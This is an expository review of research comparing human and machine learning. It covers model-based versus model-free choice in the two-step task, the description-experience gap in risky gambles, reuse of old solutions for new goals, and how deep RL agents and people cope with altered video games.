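Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task in which people who plan choose differently from people who repeat choices that were rewarded. On each of 201 trials, a participant picks one of two symbols. Symbol 1 usually leads to a blue screen and symbol 2 to a pink one (a common transition), but on 30% of trials the chosen symbol leads to the other screen (a rare transition). These probabilities never change. Each screen offers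 two more symbols, which pay out money with probabilities that drift slowly, so participants have to keep learning.

Suppose a player thinks that each of the four symbols on the coloured screens wins half the time. She picks symbol 1, lands on the pink screen through a rare transition, and wins with one of the symbols there. Her estimate for that symbol rises to, say, 0.7.

A model-free learner, which acts on stored values, credits the win to the choice that came before it. In the simplest version, symbol 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while symbol 2 stays at 0.5, so the learner picks symbol 1 again. A model-based learner works out where each symbol is likely to lead. The best option is now worth 0.7 on the pink screen and 0.5 on the blue one, which gives:

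- Symbol 1: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56
- Symbol 2: 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.64

This learner switches to symbol 2, the more reliable way back to the pink screen. Over many trials, the two methods produce different patterns in how often a player repeats the first choice.

| Previous trial | Model-free learner | Model-based learner |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | more likely to repeat | more likely to repeat |
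| Rare transition, win | more likely to repeat | less likely to repeat |
| Common transition, no win | less likely to repeat | less likely to repeat |
| Rare transition, no win | less likely to repeat | more likely to repeat |

The 17 participants showed a mix of the two patterns. Winning made them more likely to repeat their first choice, but less so after a rare transition. Daw and colleagues fitted a model that combines the two kinds of value, and the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. With those weights, the player in the example would stay with symbol 1, because its combined value is 0.65 and the other symbol's is 0.55.

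### Habit or misunderstanding?

Experimenters usually explain the two-step task's structure beforehand, but with abstract symbols and probabilities. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, asked whether apparently model-free choices could come from people who plan with a wrong idea of the task. In a later essay, also called *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, they say they began to suspect this after an experiment on habits, in which rewards had negative effects that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that participants had misunderstood the task.

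They therefore rewrote the instructions as stories that gave a reason for the rare transitions. In one, the player is a musician who chooses between two magic carpets, each bound for a different mountain. Strong winds sometimes force a carpet to land on the other mountain. Wherever the carpet lands, the player picks a lamp, and the genie inside pays a gold coin if he is in the mood for music. The second story is about spaceships. Both stories kept the transition and reward probabilities of the original task.

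The median model-based weight was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships, among 45 people in total. It had been 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 in a replication with 206 people. Because the comparison was with earlier experiments, differences between the participants may explain part of the increase.

Feher da Silva and Hare also simulated players who always planned but misunderstood the task. One kind moved its estimate 80% of the way to the latest outcome after a common transition but only 20% after a rare one. If all estimates start at 0.5, a win after a common transition makes repeating the choice worth 0.16 more than switching, while a win after a rare transition makes it worth 0.04 less. These effects would cancel for a planner with a single learning rate, but here winning makes repetition more likely on average. The standard analysis counts that as model-free learning,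 so it classified these simulated planners as a mixture of model-based and model-free learners.

The spaceship version allowed a further test because different pictures on its first screen could have the same meaning. A model-free learner should credit a win to the picture it chose, but a win had a similar effect on people's next choice when the next trial showed other pictures with the same meaning. Feher da Silva and Hare concluded that even the small remaining effect of reward came from participants using a wrong model of the task. Their full paper, *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), extended the argument with new experiments and reanalyses of published data.

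Later results support a weaker conclusion. Other researchers repeated the carpet experiment with 59 students and again found a mixture of the two strategies, even after excluding everyone who had answered a comprehension question incorrectly. In a second group, each option stayed in the same place on the screen, so choosing it always meant pressing the same key. Winning then had a somewhat larger direct effect on whether people repeated their choice, as one would expect if they were forming habits, but the fitted model-based weight hardly changed.

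Conversely, sophisticated model-free learning may look like planning, as Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) note in their review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*. For example, a player could get into the habit of picking symbol 2 after any win on the pink screen without considering where the symbols lead. The fitted weights are therefore better evidence that instructions change behaviour than of how much people plan.

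### Learning the structure without an explanation

A more direct way to study access to the rules is to withhold them at first. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) simplified the two-step task so that people could start with almost no instructions. Participants chose between an upper and a lower circle, then a circle on the left or right lit up and sometimes gave a coin. Each first choice led to its usual side 80% of the time. The researchers did not explain this pattern or the chances of reward.

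Only 10 of 67 healthy volunteers showed detectable model-based choice in their third session, after two sessions of 300 trials each. The researchers then explained the task's structure to some of the others before a fourth session.

| Volunteers not detectably model-based in session 3 | Number | Model-based in session 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Heard an explanation | 41 | 21 (51%) |
| Heard no explanation | 16 | 1 (6%) |

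A short explanation did more than hundreds of trials of practice. Misunderstanding doesn't easily account for the earlier model-free choices, because three simulated planners with wrong beliefs about the task fitted the data worse than the standard models did, though other wrong beliefs might fit better. Haste was not the main cause, since only 3 of 20 people were detectably model-based by the third session of a slower version.

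People had nevertheless learned something about the structure. Even in the first session, they took 399 milliseconds on average to press the second key after a common transition and 514 after a rare one, so they were already preparing for the usual side. Their choices showed no significant sign of this knowledge. *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2020) found a similar separation between what people know about a task and how they choose.

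How much people plan can also depend on what the task demands, according to *When models matter* (Held, Lesage and colleagues, 2025). Planning was worth the effort in the task with circles, where volunteers whose choices shifted more towards the model-based pattern also collected more rewards (a correlation of 0.41).

### A gamble read about and a gamble sampled

In the two-step task, an explanation moves people towards planning. With gambles, the way people learn the probabilities can reverse which option most of them prefer. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices such as this one:

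- lose 3 points for certain
- take a 10% chance of losing 32 points, and otherwise lose nothing

Half the students read each option's amounts and probabilities. The others saw two unmarked buttons, one for each option. Every press showed an outcome drawn at random from that button's option, and these students could press as often as they liked before making one choice for real money.

Of those who read the description, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who sampled. The gamble is slightly worse on average, losing 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points. In another problem, students chose between a certain 3 points and an 80% chance of 4. The rarer outcome here is getting nothing, and again more people took the risk after sampling (88%) than after reading (36%). In all six problems, readers chose as if they gave the rarer outcome more weight than samplers did, and the difference was statistically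 significant in five.

A large part of the difference comes from sampling error. Students typically drew about seven times from each option, and a 10% outcome fails to appear in seven draws nearly half the time (0.9⁷ = 0.48). In the problem with the 32-point loss, 12 of the 25 samplers saw the loss less often than its true probability implied, and all 12 gambled. Of the other 13, six (46%) gambled, which is much closer to the readers' 36%, though the groups are too small to show whether the remaining difference is real.

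Recent draws also counted for more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, while those in the first half predicted 59%. A rare outcome is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so giving more weight to recent draws also reduces its influence.

### What remains without sampling error

Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, combined data from more than 6,000 people and 70,000 choices. On average, description and experience differed by 9.7 percentage points in how often people chose as if they gave the rare outcome extra weight. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain, as in the examples above, and almost zero when both were risky. A second measure, based on the predictions of a standard theory of risky choice,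 showed a smaller but noticeable gap for two risky options. In 36% of the trials where people decided when to stop sampling, at least one possible outcome never came up.

Researchers have tried to remove sampling error by requiring people to draw 100 times, by arranging the draws to match the true probabilities, or by describing to readers the frequencies that a particular sampler had seen. This last method can make the choice trivial. If the sampler never saw the rare prize of 32 points, the reader chooses between 0 for certain and 3 for certain. Across these and similar studies, an average gap of 14.8 points remained, with individual results from 3.5 to 26.1. Subtracting this average from the usual gap wouldn't give the share due to sampling error, because the studies used different methods and several reduced the error without removing it.

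Wulff and colleagues therefore also looked at just the trials in which the frequencies people saw were within 10% of the true probabilities. In these trials, an outcome with a 10% probability had appeared 9% to 11% of the time. Six problems had enough such trials to examine, and a gap remained in five of them. Sampling error is thus a major cause of the gap but not the only one. Cubitt, Kopsacheilis and Starmer (2022), in *An inquiry into the nature and causes of the Description-Experience gap*, also hold that some gap clearly exists but that its causes are unsettled.

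### Failed transfer or different information?

The reader and the sampler face the same formal problem, but a sampler who has drawn seven zeros has no evidence that a loss of 32 is possible. A Q-learning program with the same seven draws would value the gamble at 0 and choose it over a certain loss of 3. A planner with the true probabilities would take the certain loss, but one that had to estimate them from those seven draws would also gamble. The difference in behaviour therefore comes from access to the rules and isn't evidence that the sampler or the program failed to transfer anything.

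Samplers still take more risks than readers when the frequencies match. Uncertainty might also justify some of this gap, but only if samplers start out believing that large losses are very rare. Somebody who has seen one loss in ten draws knows less than somebody who has read "10%", since that sample is compatible with true rates from about 0.3% to 45%. But if all rates seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after one loss in ten would be 2/12, or 17%. The gamble would then lose 5.3 points on average, and the sampler should be more reluctant to take it than the reader. If samplers don't expect large losses to be that rare, the cause is more likely to lie in how people remember and weigh what they saw.

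A lack of information is a weaker explanation for the results of the task with circles. In 900 trials, people saw about 180 rare transitions, and their key presses showed that they had learned which transition to expect. Most still didn't use this knowledge when choosing, although it would probably have earned them more. They resemble the people who remembered the fortress story but didn't apply it to the tumour. The parallel is incomplete because the explanation before the fourth session described the whole structure, whereas people given the fortress hint were only told that a story might help. Twenty of the 41 people who heard the explanation still showed no detectable planning.

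None of these experiments measured how well people carry knowledge from practice to a description or the reverse. The gambling experiments used separate groups of readers and samplers. Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues explained the task to people who had already practised it, but had no group that heard the same explanation at the start, so they could not tell whether 900 trials of practice made the explanation more useful or left people with habits that interfered with it.

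The results also affect comparisons between people and machines. If an experimenter explains the two-step task to people but gives a Q-learning program only the rewards, people may seem better planners only because they were told the rules. A fairer comparison would include people who had to work out the task's structure and a program that was given it. Evidence from the task with circles suggests that many people given no explanation would behave much like the Q-learning program.

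## People given new goals in a world they already know

A guest who wants the suitcase in room B instead of room C is setting a new task in a familiar world. Researchers have studied how people handle such changes by letting them learn a small world and then changing what earns points in it. In most of these experiments, people know exactly what the new goal is but have to work out how to reach it. They can use what they learned while pursuing other goals.

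### Three ways to reuse earlier learning

The most flexible way to handle new goals is to keep a model of the world and plan afresh for each one, as the model-based robot in the three rooms does. But the planning has to happen when the new goal arrives, and the amount of calculation grows quickly with the size of the world.

A second way is to store what each learned policy brings about, separately from what those outcomes are worth. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, describe every step by a list of features φ, such as whether the robot delivers a suitcase, and every task by a list of weights w, which are the points each feature earns. The successor features of a policy π are the discounted totals of the features that it can expect to produce:

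ψ^π(s, a) = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]

Here the robot takes action a in state s and follows π from then on, and E is the average over chance outcomes. To get the policy's value in any task, the robot multiplies each total by its weight and adds up the results:

Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a) · w

If it has stored several policies π₁, π₂ and so on, it takes the action with the highest value under any of them. This is called generalised policy improvement:

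π_new(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ Q^πᵢ(s, a)

Suppose a robot in room B has learned two rounds. The left round delivers a suitcase on its third action and a hatbox on its fifth. The right round delivers a hatbox on its second action and a letter on its third. The totals below use a discount factor of 0.9.

| | Suitcases | Hatboxes | Letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left round | 0.81 | 0.656 | 0 |
| Right round | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

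The robot learned the left round when only suitcases earned points and the right round when only letters did. Now a suitcase earns 1 point, a hatbox 2 and a letter nothing. The left round is worth 0.81 + 2 × 0.656 = 2.12 and the right round 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, so the robot goes left without any new trials. If only hatboxes earn points, the right round is worth more, so the robot goes right.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored policy from every state, provided the stored values are exact. If the values are wrong by up to ε, the policy can fall short of the best stored policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε in this example. It can beat all the stored policies by following different ones in different states, but it need not be the best policy for the new task. A hatbox several steps away from both rounds doesn't appear in either total, so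 the robot has no reason to fetch it. The review *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) points out that the weights also can't specify an order, such as suitcases before hatboxes.

The third way is to learn one value function that takes the goal as an input, Q(s, a, g), usually with a neural network. The routes to a grocery and to the coffee shop beside it may be mostly the same, so what the network learns about one goal can improve its estimates for the other. The network tends to do badly on goals in places it hasn't explored.

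### Choosing among old solutions

*Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans* (Tomov, Schulz and Gershman, 2021) compared people with algorithms of all three kinds and with a model-free learner. Participants made two choices in a row to reach places with different features. Before each trial, they saw how much each feature was worth (its weight). After training on several sets of weights, each participant had a single trial with a new set.

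The choice on that trial distinguishes planning from reuse when the best route for the new weights is one that nobody needed during training. A planner with a complete model takes that route, while an agent with successor features takes the better of its old routes. People tended to take the better old route. Tomov and colleagues found this pattern in three exploratory experiments and then in a large preregistered one. Their conclusion applies only to participants who learned the task, and one choice per person is weak evidence of how any individual decided.

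In *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) used a simpler game with many more test trials and recorded brain activity. On each trial, the 38 participants saw the prices of three kinds of gem and chose one of four cities. Each city held a fixed number of each gem. Participants knew how to calculate the profit but had to learn these numbers from feedback. The table shows the profits for two of the four sets of training prices and for all four sets of test prices.

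| Prices of the three gems | Sydney (120, 50, 110) | Tokyo (60, 200, 20) | New York (90, 80, 190) | London (140, 150, 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: 1, −1, 0 | 70 | −140 | 10 | −10 |
| Training: −1, 1, 0 | −70 | 140 | −10 | 10 |
| Test: 2, −1, −1 | 80 | −100 | −90 | 90 |
| Test: −1, 1, 1 | 40 | 160 | 180 | 50 |
| Test: 1, −1, 1 | 180 | −120 | 200 | 30 |
| Test: 1, 1, −1 | 60 | 240 | −20 | 250 |

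Sydney or Tokyo was always best in training, and New York or London was always best in the test. Participants played six blocks, with the cities and gems shuffled each time, and got no feedback on test trials.

People chose one of the two trained cities on 69% of test trials, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. When they did, they picked the better of the two 93% of the time, so they weren't just repeating a habit. They averaged 147 points per test trial. Random choices would have earned 77, always choosing the better trained city 165, and perfect choices 180. Unlike most people who had read the fortress story, they used their earlier solutions without a hint, but the cities and gems on the screen were the same ones they had just worked with.

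Planning with an incomplete model could also explain some of these choices. The third gem was worth nothing in the training tasks, so people had little reason to learn how many each city held. A planner who compared all four cities but ignored that gem would choose Sydney, Tokyo, Sydney and London on the four test tasks. Successor features predict the same first three choices but Tokyo on the fourth, where people split evenly between Tokyo and London. A mixture of people who reused old solutions and people who planned with an incomplete model would fit this pattern well. From the second block on, participants could have known that the third gem would matter later, but they may still have remembered poorly how many each city held. Hall-McMaster and colleagues accept that their design can't rule out planning with a partial model or a noisy memory. They also found that people with less accurate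 memories of the two untrained cities reused old solutions more (a correlation of 0.49).

The brain data give some support to reuse. The researchers trained a program to recognise from brain activity which city a person was seeing, and applied it to the test trials. In visual areas at the back and underside of the brain, it assigned the better of the trained cities a probability of 28%, compared with 25% by chance and about 24% for the city that was best. Part of this signal appeared too early to be a response to the cities on the screen, so people were probably recalling them. The signal was also stronger in people who reused the trained city more often (correlation 0.45).

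A region of the prefrontal cortex showed a smaller effect, which disappeared when the researchers excluded the trials on which people chose the city in question. They found no sign of the gem numbers that an agent with successor features would need for its calculation. The brain data therefore show that people prioritized cities that had been rewarding before, but not how they worked out which one to choose.

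### Practising goals that nobody has set yet

Successor features are little use for a goal that lies just off every known route. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, propose that people prepare for such goals in advance. Somebody who walks to a coffee shop and passes a grocery may later imagine turning off to the grocery, and remember how to get there. Their algorithm, Multitask Preplay, works like this:

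1. The agent pursues a goal g and stores the run.
2. Later it replays part of the run. At each state along the way, it picks another goal g′ that it could have pursued from there.
3. It simulates a short run from that state with a model of the world, choosing the actions that maximise αQ(s, a, g) + α′Q(s, a, g′), where α and α′ are the weights on the two goals.
4. It uses the simulated run to update its values for both goals, and the real run to update its values for other goals as well.

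The result is a value function that takes the goal as an input and is trained partly on imagined experience. An older method, Dyna, also learns from simulated runs, but only for the goal the agent was pursuing. Relabelling failed attempts, as described earlier, covers other goals, but only those the agent reached.

An agent can draw false conclusions about one goal from a run aimed at another. If it walked past the grocery, what happened afterwards doesn't show how quickly it could have got there. The algorithm therefore passes later rewards back along a run only while the actions match those it would now choose for g′. Where they differ, it uses its current estimate instead. It also lowers the values of actions that don't occur in the real runs, because experience might otherwise never correct an overestimate.

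Carvalho and colleagues tested the theory in several maze experiments with 100 people each. Participants saw the whole maze from above and learned to fetch some objects, then had to fetch a different object near a training path. In the first experiment, they followed a training path part of the way on 62% of trials, although a shorter route was available. They also made their first move faster on those trials. If they had planned each route from scratch, they should not have started faster on a longer route.

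In the second experiment, a shortcut opened before the test. The old path took 61 steps and the new one 55, but people still used the old path 63% of the time. Multitask Preplay used it 99.5% of the time. Breadth-first search, which always finds the shortest route, never used the old path. Depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can before trying another, used it 39% of the time. Carvalho and colleagues conclude that people match Multitask Preplay best, but on this measure people were closer to depth-first search. The response times are better evidence that people had stored something useful.

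Two more experiments relied only on response times. People started either at a place on one of their training paths or in an unfamiliar part of the maze. They made their first move slightly faster from the familiar place, even when the route from there was longer (56 steps rather than 44). They were also faster from the familiar place when both routes were the same length and the route from there left the training path immediately. This fits the idea that they had already worked out where to leave the path, but people may also need less time to work out where they are in a familiar place.

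In most of the maze experiments, participants knew during training which object they would have to fetch later, so they had good reason to plan for it. Under the theory, people should prepare even for goals nobody has mentioned. To test this, one version of the last experiment had two possible objects near the path, and participants did not know which would be the target. The advantage of the familiar start was no smaller than when people knew the target (a median difference in log response time of 0.17, compared with 0.11).

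Carvalho and colleagues also had people mine gemstones in Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. People used a training path to reach the new stone on 67% of trials, whether or not they had known which stone it would be. They could see the full map during training but only the area around them in the test. Any other route would have required remembering the map, so a familiar path was a sensible choice even for somebody who had never thought about the new stone.

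### The same idea in artificial agents

Carvalho and colleagues then trained artificial agents on the full game of Craftax, in which one score rewards many subtasks that depend on each other. After training on up to 512 maps, each agent played on 10,000 new ones. Multitask Preplay scored higher than Dyna as the number of training maps grew, although both had a million steps of real experience and the same number of simulated runs. It also beat model-free learners that had ten million steps. Its advantage was clearest on subtasks that require completing several others first.

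The comparison with Dyna is good evidence that it matters which goals an agent practises. It doesn't show that the agents could have practised usefully without knowing the rules, because both methods used a perfect simulator that could start from any state they had visited. The agents also received a list of the subtasks available in each state. An agent that had to learn its own simulator might practise the wrong things. Multitask Preplay also did worse when the researchers removed the patterns in which objects appear near each other, since practising a nearby goal is most useful if similar goals will be nearby on the next map.

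The results for people and artificial agents concern different kinds of transfer. The people got a new goal on a map they had seen, while the agents got new maps with the same overall score. Carvalho and colleagues didn't test people on new maps because the sessions would have been too long.

### A model, stored predictions or both

People could have adapted to new goals in these experiments by using a model or by using stored predictions. An experiment by Momennejad and colleagues (2017), which *Predictive representations* describes, separates the two by changing either the rewards or the connections between places. People first learned two sequences:

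- place 1 leads to place 3 and then to place 5, which pays $10
- place 2 leads to place 4 and then to place 6, which pays $1

They then had more experience starting from places 3 and 4, without seeing places 1 and 2. For some, the two rewards had switched, so place 5 now paid $1 and place 6 paid $10. For others, the connections had switched, so place 3 now led to place 6 and place 4 led to place 5. In both cases, place 2 was now the better start.

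Whether the rewards or the connections changed, a planner with an up-to-date model would choose place 2, and a model-free learner would stay with place 1. An agent that had stored where each starting place leads would adapt only to the new rewards. After the connections switched, it would still predict that place 1 leads to place 5 and its $10. People adapted to both changes, but significantly better to the new rewards.

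People might simply have learned new rewards faster than new connections, so Momennejad and colleagues added a version in which people's own choices determined which places they visited. A place that people had learned to avoid then became valuable. Only a reward had changed, but stored predictions would contain little about that place. People did about as badly as after a change of connections, which supports a mixture of planning and stored predictions.

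A mixture also fits the results from the maze with the shortcut, where people used the old path more often than the planners and less often than Multitask Preplay. If people used a prepared solution on some trials and found the shortest route on the others, they used the prepared one on about 63% of trials. If their planning resembled depth-first search, which takes the old path fairly often anyway, the figure would be about 39%. The data don't show which figure is closer, and a theory that allows any proportion is hard to refute. Still, each explanation alone fits some of the results poorly. Artificial learners with only stored solutions rarely reached the new objects, which people reached consistently, and planning alone doesn't explain why people were quicker to start on longer, familiar routes.

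Multitask Preplay also blurs the distinction, because the agent needs a model to produce the solutions it stores. On this theory, people do much of their planning before they need the result, so a quick, inflexible choice on a test trial is weak evidence that a person has no model of the world.

In both the gem game and the shortcut maze, old solutions were almost as good as the best ones. Always choosing the better trained city would have earned 92% of the maximum, and the old path was only six steps longer than the new one. Hall-McMaster and colleagues acknowledge that people may plan more when an old solution is much worse than the best one. An agent designed to imitate people's reuse would need a way to tell when an old solution is no longer good enough.

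### Carrying over goals and movements, together or apart

A person who recognises part of a new situation has to decide how much of the rest will also be the same. Someone who can play a song on the piano and also knows how to play the guitar can work out the song on the guitar. But if pianists play only jazz and guitarists play only folk, a listener can predict the music from the instrument. Franklin and Frank (2020), in *Generalizing to generalize*, tested whether people treat goals and movements as separate or linked.

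Participants moved a circle around a six-by-six grid to one of several labelled goals. The circle's colour indicated the context. In each context, participants had to learn which keys moved the circle in which direction and which goal gave a reward. The grid stayed the same, but the goal and some of the rules could change, so the task could change more broadly than it does with new gem prices.

In the first experiment, two of the three training contexts shared one set of keys and had goal A. The third had different keys and goal B. Suppose a player finds that the third context's keys work in a new context. If she treats keys and goals as belonging together, she should try B, because those keys have always gone with B. If she treats them as separate, she should try A, the goal in two of the three contexts. Franklin and Frank gave the third context twice as many trials so that people practised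 both goals equally often. In the test, some participants met the old pairings again and others met switched pairings.

Which approach is better depends on how the contexts are related. If keys reliably predict goals, a learner who ignores the connection loses useful information. If the connection is weak or accidental, a learner who relies on it goes to the wrong goal and needs more experience to cover all the combinations. With four sets of keys and five goals, there are nine things to learn separately but 20 possible pairs. Franklin and Frank therefore argue that a good learner should keep track of which approach has predicted better so far.

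Across three experiments, people adjusted in this way. They tended to carry goals and keys over together when training had paired them consistently, and separately when it had not. When the evidence was ambiguous, they showed a mixture of the two. No single fixed strategy fitted all three experiments. Nobody had told people that anything would carry over. Reusing the keys always helped, but Franklin and Frank had designed all but one of the conditions so that carrying over goals was a disadvantage.

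People can also separate the useful and useless parts of what they know about the world's structure. Hall-McMaster, Wittkuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Entorhinal Cortex Signals Dimensions of Past Experience That Can Be Generalized*, taught 40 people the order of the animal enclosures in one part of a zoo. Each animal had its own food pellet with a particular shape and texture, and people learned to plan the pellets for a trip. They then planned trips through another part of the zoo, with different animals. For some participants, the shapes followed the same order as before and the textures a new one, and for others it was the reverse, but nobody told them about the shared order.

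People were 7.7 percentage points more accurate on the feature whose order they could reuse, and the advantage was largest early on. During that period, activity in the entorhinal cortex, a region involved in memory and navigation, was more similar between the two parts of the zoo when people were planning with that feature. The benefit varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 17.6 points. The experiment required thorough knowledge of the first part of the zoo, and eight of the 52 people recruited didn't complete the training in time.

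## People and learning agents on altered video games

Few of the experiments so far gave people and trained agents the same altered task. Video games make this possible, since both can play them and a programmer can change one rule at a time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) used HackAtari, a collection of modified Atari games. Robustness tests usually make a game harder, which hurts people's performance too, so the researchers looked for changes that should make it easier. In Freeway, for example, the player has to get a chicken across a busy road, and one variation stops the cars.

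Delfosse and colleagues trained most of their agents on the original games for 200 million frames and tested them on the variations without further training. Some agents received pixels and others a list of the objects on the screen. The agents' scores fell heavily on the supposedly easier versions, across several learning algorithms and network designs, and replacing pixels with objects did not eliminate the drop. For comparison, 128 people played 15 of the games and one variation of each, and they mostly coped with the changes.

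### The shortcut in Pong

A trained agent can fail at Pong when the game is made easier. Pong is a simple form of table tennis in which each player moves a paddle up and down. The computer opponent follows the ball, so its paddle is nearly always at the ball's height, and an agent can play well by watching the opponent instead of the ball. If the ball and the opponent's paddle are both at height 40, "go to the ball" and "go to the opponent" send the agent's paddle to the same place. The two rules earn almost the same reward throughout training, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer the one a person would consider correct.

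In the variation, the opponent stands still after hitting the ball. If the opponent stops at height 40 and the ball arrives at 10, an agent that copies the opponent is 30 units too high. Researchers call a rule like copying the opponent a shortcut, because it works in training only through a coincidence that may not hold elsewhere. Training on games that break the coincidence could remove the shortcut, but the designer has to suspect it first. Giving the agent a list of objects doesn't remove the shortcut, since the list includes the opponent's position as well as the ball's.

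### How much the comparison shows

The human scores served partly to check that the variations were easier. The table gives average scores for three games, including those of a player who presses buttons at random.

| Game and variation | People, original | People, variation | Random play, original | Random play, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, "paint roller player" | 115 | 360 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
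| Asterix, "obelix" | 1,358 | 20,384 | 219 | 2,063 |
| Bank Heist, "two police cars" | 269 | 242 | 13 | 0 |

People scored 15 times as high in the altered Asterix as in the original, but random play also scored nine times as high, so much of the rise probably came from more generous scoring. People's scores tripled in Amidar, though the margins of error are wide (46 to 220 for the original and 52 to 930 for the variation), and hardly changed in Bank Heist. These results fit the claim that people cope with the changes, but they don't show that every variation is easier.

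People and agents also played under different conditions. People first saw a page explaining the game, then had 15 minutes on the variation and could learn as they played, while the agents' policies were fixed. The people were beginners, who scored 115 on the original version of Amidar, compared with 7,128 for an expert. The agents had played for more than 900 hours at the console's 60 frames per second. A highly trained player can lose more points when the game changes, and people with 900 hours of practice might also rely on shortcuts.

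A fairer test would let the agents keep learning for the same 15 minutes, or 54,000 frames, and would report people's first attempt on the variation separately. It would give the explanation to both people and agents or to neither. It would also include people and agents who played only the variation, because a good score there may reflect fast learning rather than transfer. Comparisons between agents also need care, since some of the object-based ones had trained on only 40 million frames.

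The agents would probably still have done poorly if they had been given as much time as people to learn the altered games, because they had needed so long to learn the originals. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed policy can fail after changes that people handle. It is weaker evidence about how much people carry over from one version to the next, because they could have worked out much of the new version while playing it.

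### What people know before they start

People can quickly work out a new game partly because they recognise what is in it. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much this helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, takes a key and reaches a door. They then made versions that hid different kinds of visual information but kept the same layout and shortest solution. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

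| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space textured like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Textured space, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
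| Plain blocks hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All visual knowledge about objects hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Knowing what a key is helped people infer the goal. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door, but only 42 of 120 did so when both were plain blocks. Knowing where the objects were mattered even more. A plain block is still an obvious place to go when the background is clear, but people did not know where to look among decoys. The 20-minute figure for the last version may underestimate the slowdown, because many people gave up and Dubey and colleagues had to raise the payment to keep others playing.

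Most of these versions change the wording, with pictures in place of names, and they slowed people down much as the monster stories did. Dubey and colleagues also redrew a smaller game and gave both versions to a reinforcement learning agent designed to seek novelty. People needed about 3,000 key presses for the normal version and 6,500 for the redrawn one, while the agent needed about 4 million for each. But the agent learned each version from scratch, so its equal results don't mean it could carry a policy from one set of pictures to the other.

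Visual knowledge explains only part of people's advantage in speed. At about 3,000 key presses a minute, the 20 minutes people took on the hardest version come to roughly 60,000, far fewer than the agent's 4 million, even though the agent played a smaller game. People still knew that things fall and that the left key moves the player left, and they could remember and reason about what they had tried.

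Written instructions add to this knowledge. In *Human Learning in Atari* (2017), Tsividis and colleagues found that people who had read the manual for Frostbite scored higher in their first game than people who hadn't.

### Learning a game as a set of rules

If people learn quickly because they think in terms of objects and causes, an agent built to do the same should also learn quickly. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* with EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling, and Planning Agent). They call the approach theory-based reinforcement learning, where the "theory" is a short program that specifies what kinds of object exist, how they move, what happens when two of them touch, and how the player wins or loses. EMPA repeats three steps as it plays.

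1. It infers the rules. For each candidate theory θ, it asks how well θ would have predicted the states s that followed its actions a, and combines this with how plausible θ was beforehand: p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) p(θ).
2. It looks for evidence. EMPA makes plans to bring together kinds of object that it hasn't yet seen touch, since those contacts tell it most about the unknown rules.
3. It plans with the most probable theory, simulating sequences of actions and searching for one that wins or produces an informative contact.

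A red block that the player has never touched might be deadly, movable or collectable. A single contact can show which is true of every red block in the game, because the rules apply to kinds of object rather than to individual objects or screen positions. With ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible games but only 45 pairs of different kinds to bring into contact.

Many games give no reward until the player has done several things in the right order, so EMPA divides a goal into subgoals and gives its planner a small reward for moving towards them. It also drops simulated states that contain little new. It plans far ahead when the game is predictable, but only a few steps ahead when things move quickly.

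Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, with each person playing some of the games. They measured learning efficiency as the share of levels won multiplied by the number of levels won per step. A player who wins all five levels in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000 = 0.005. A player who wins two of the five in 250,000 steps scores 0.4 × 2/250,000 = 0.0000032, about 1,600 times less.

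EMPA was more efficient than people on about two-thirds of the 90 games, and its efficiency was within a factor of ten of theirs on 79. DDQN, a deep reinforcement learning method, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a later method that learns faster on Atari, did no better than DDQN on average.

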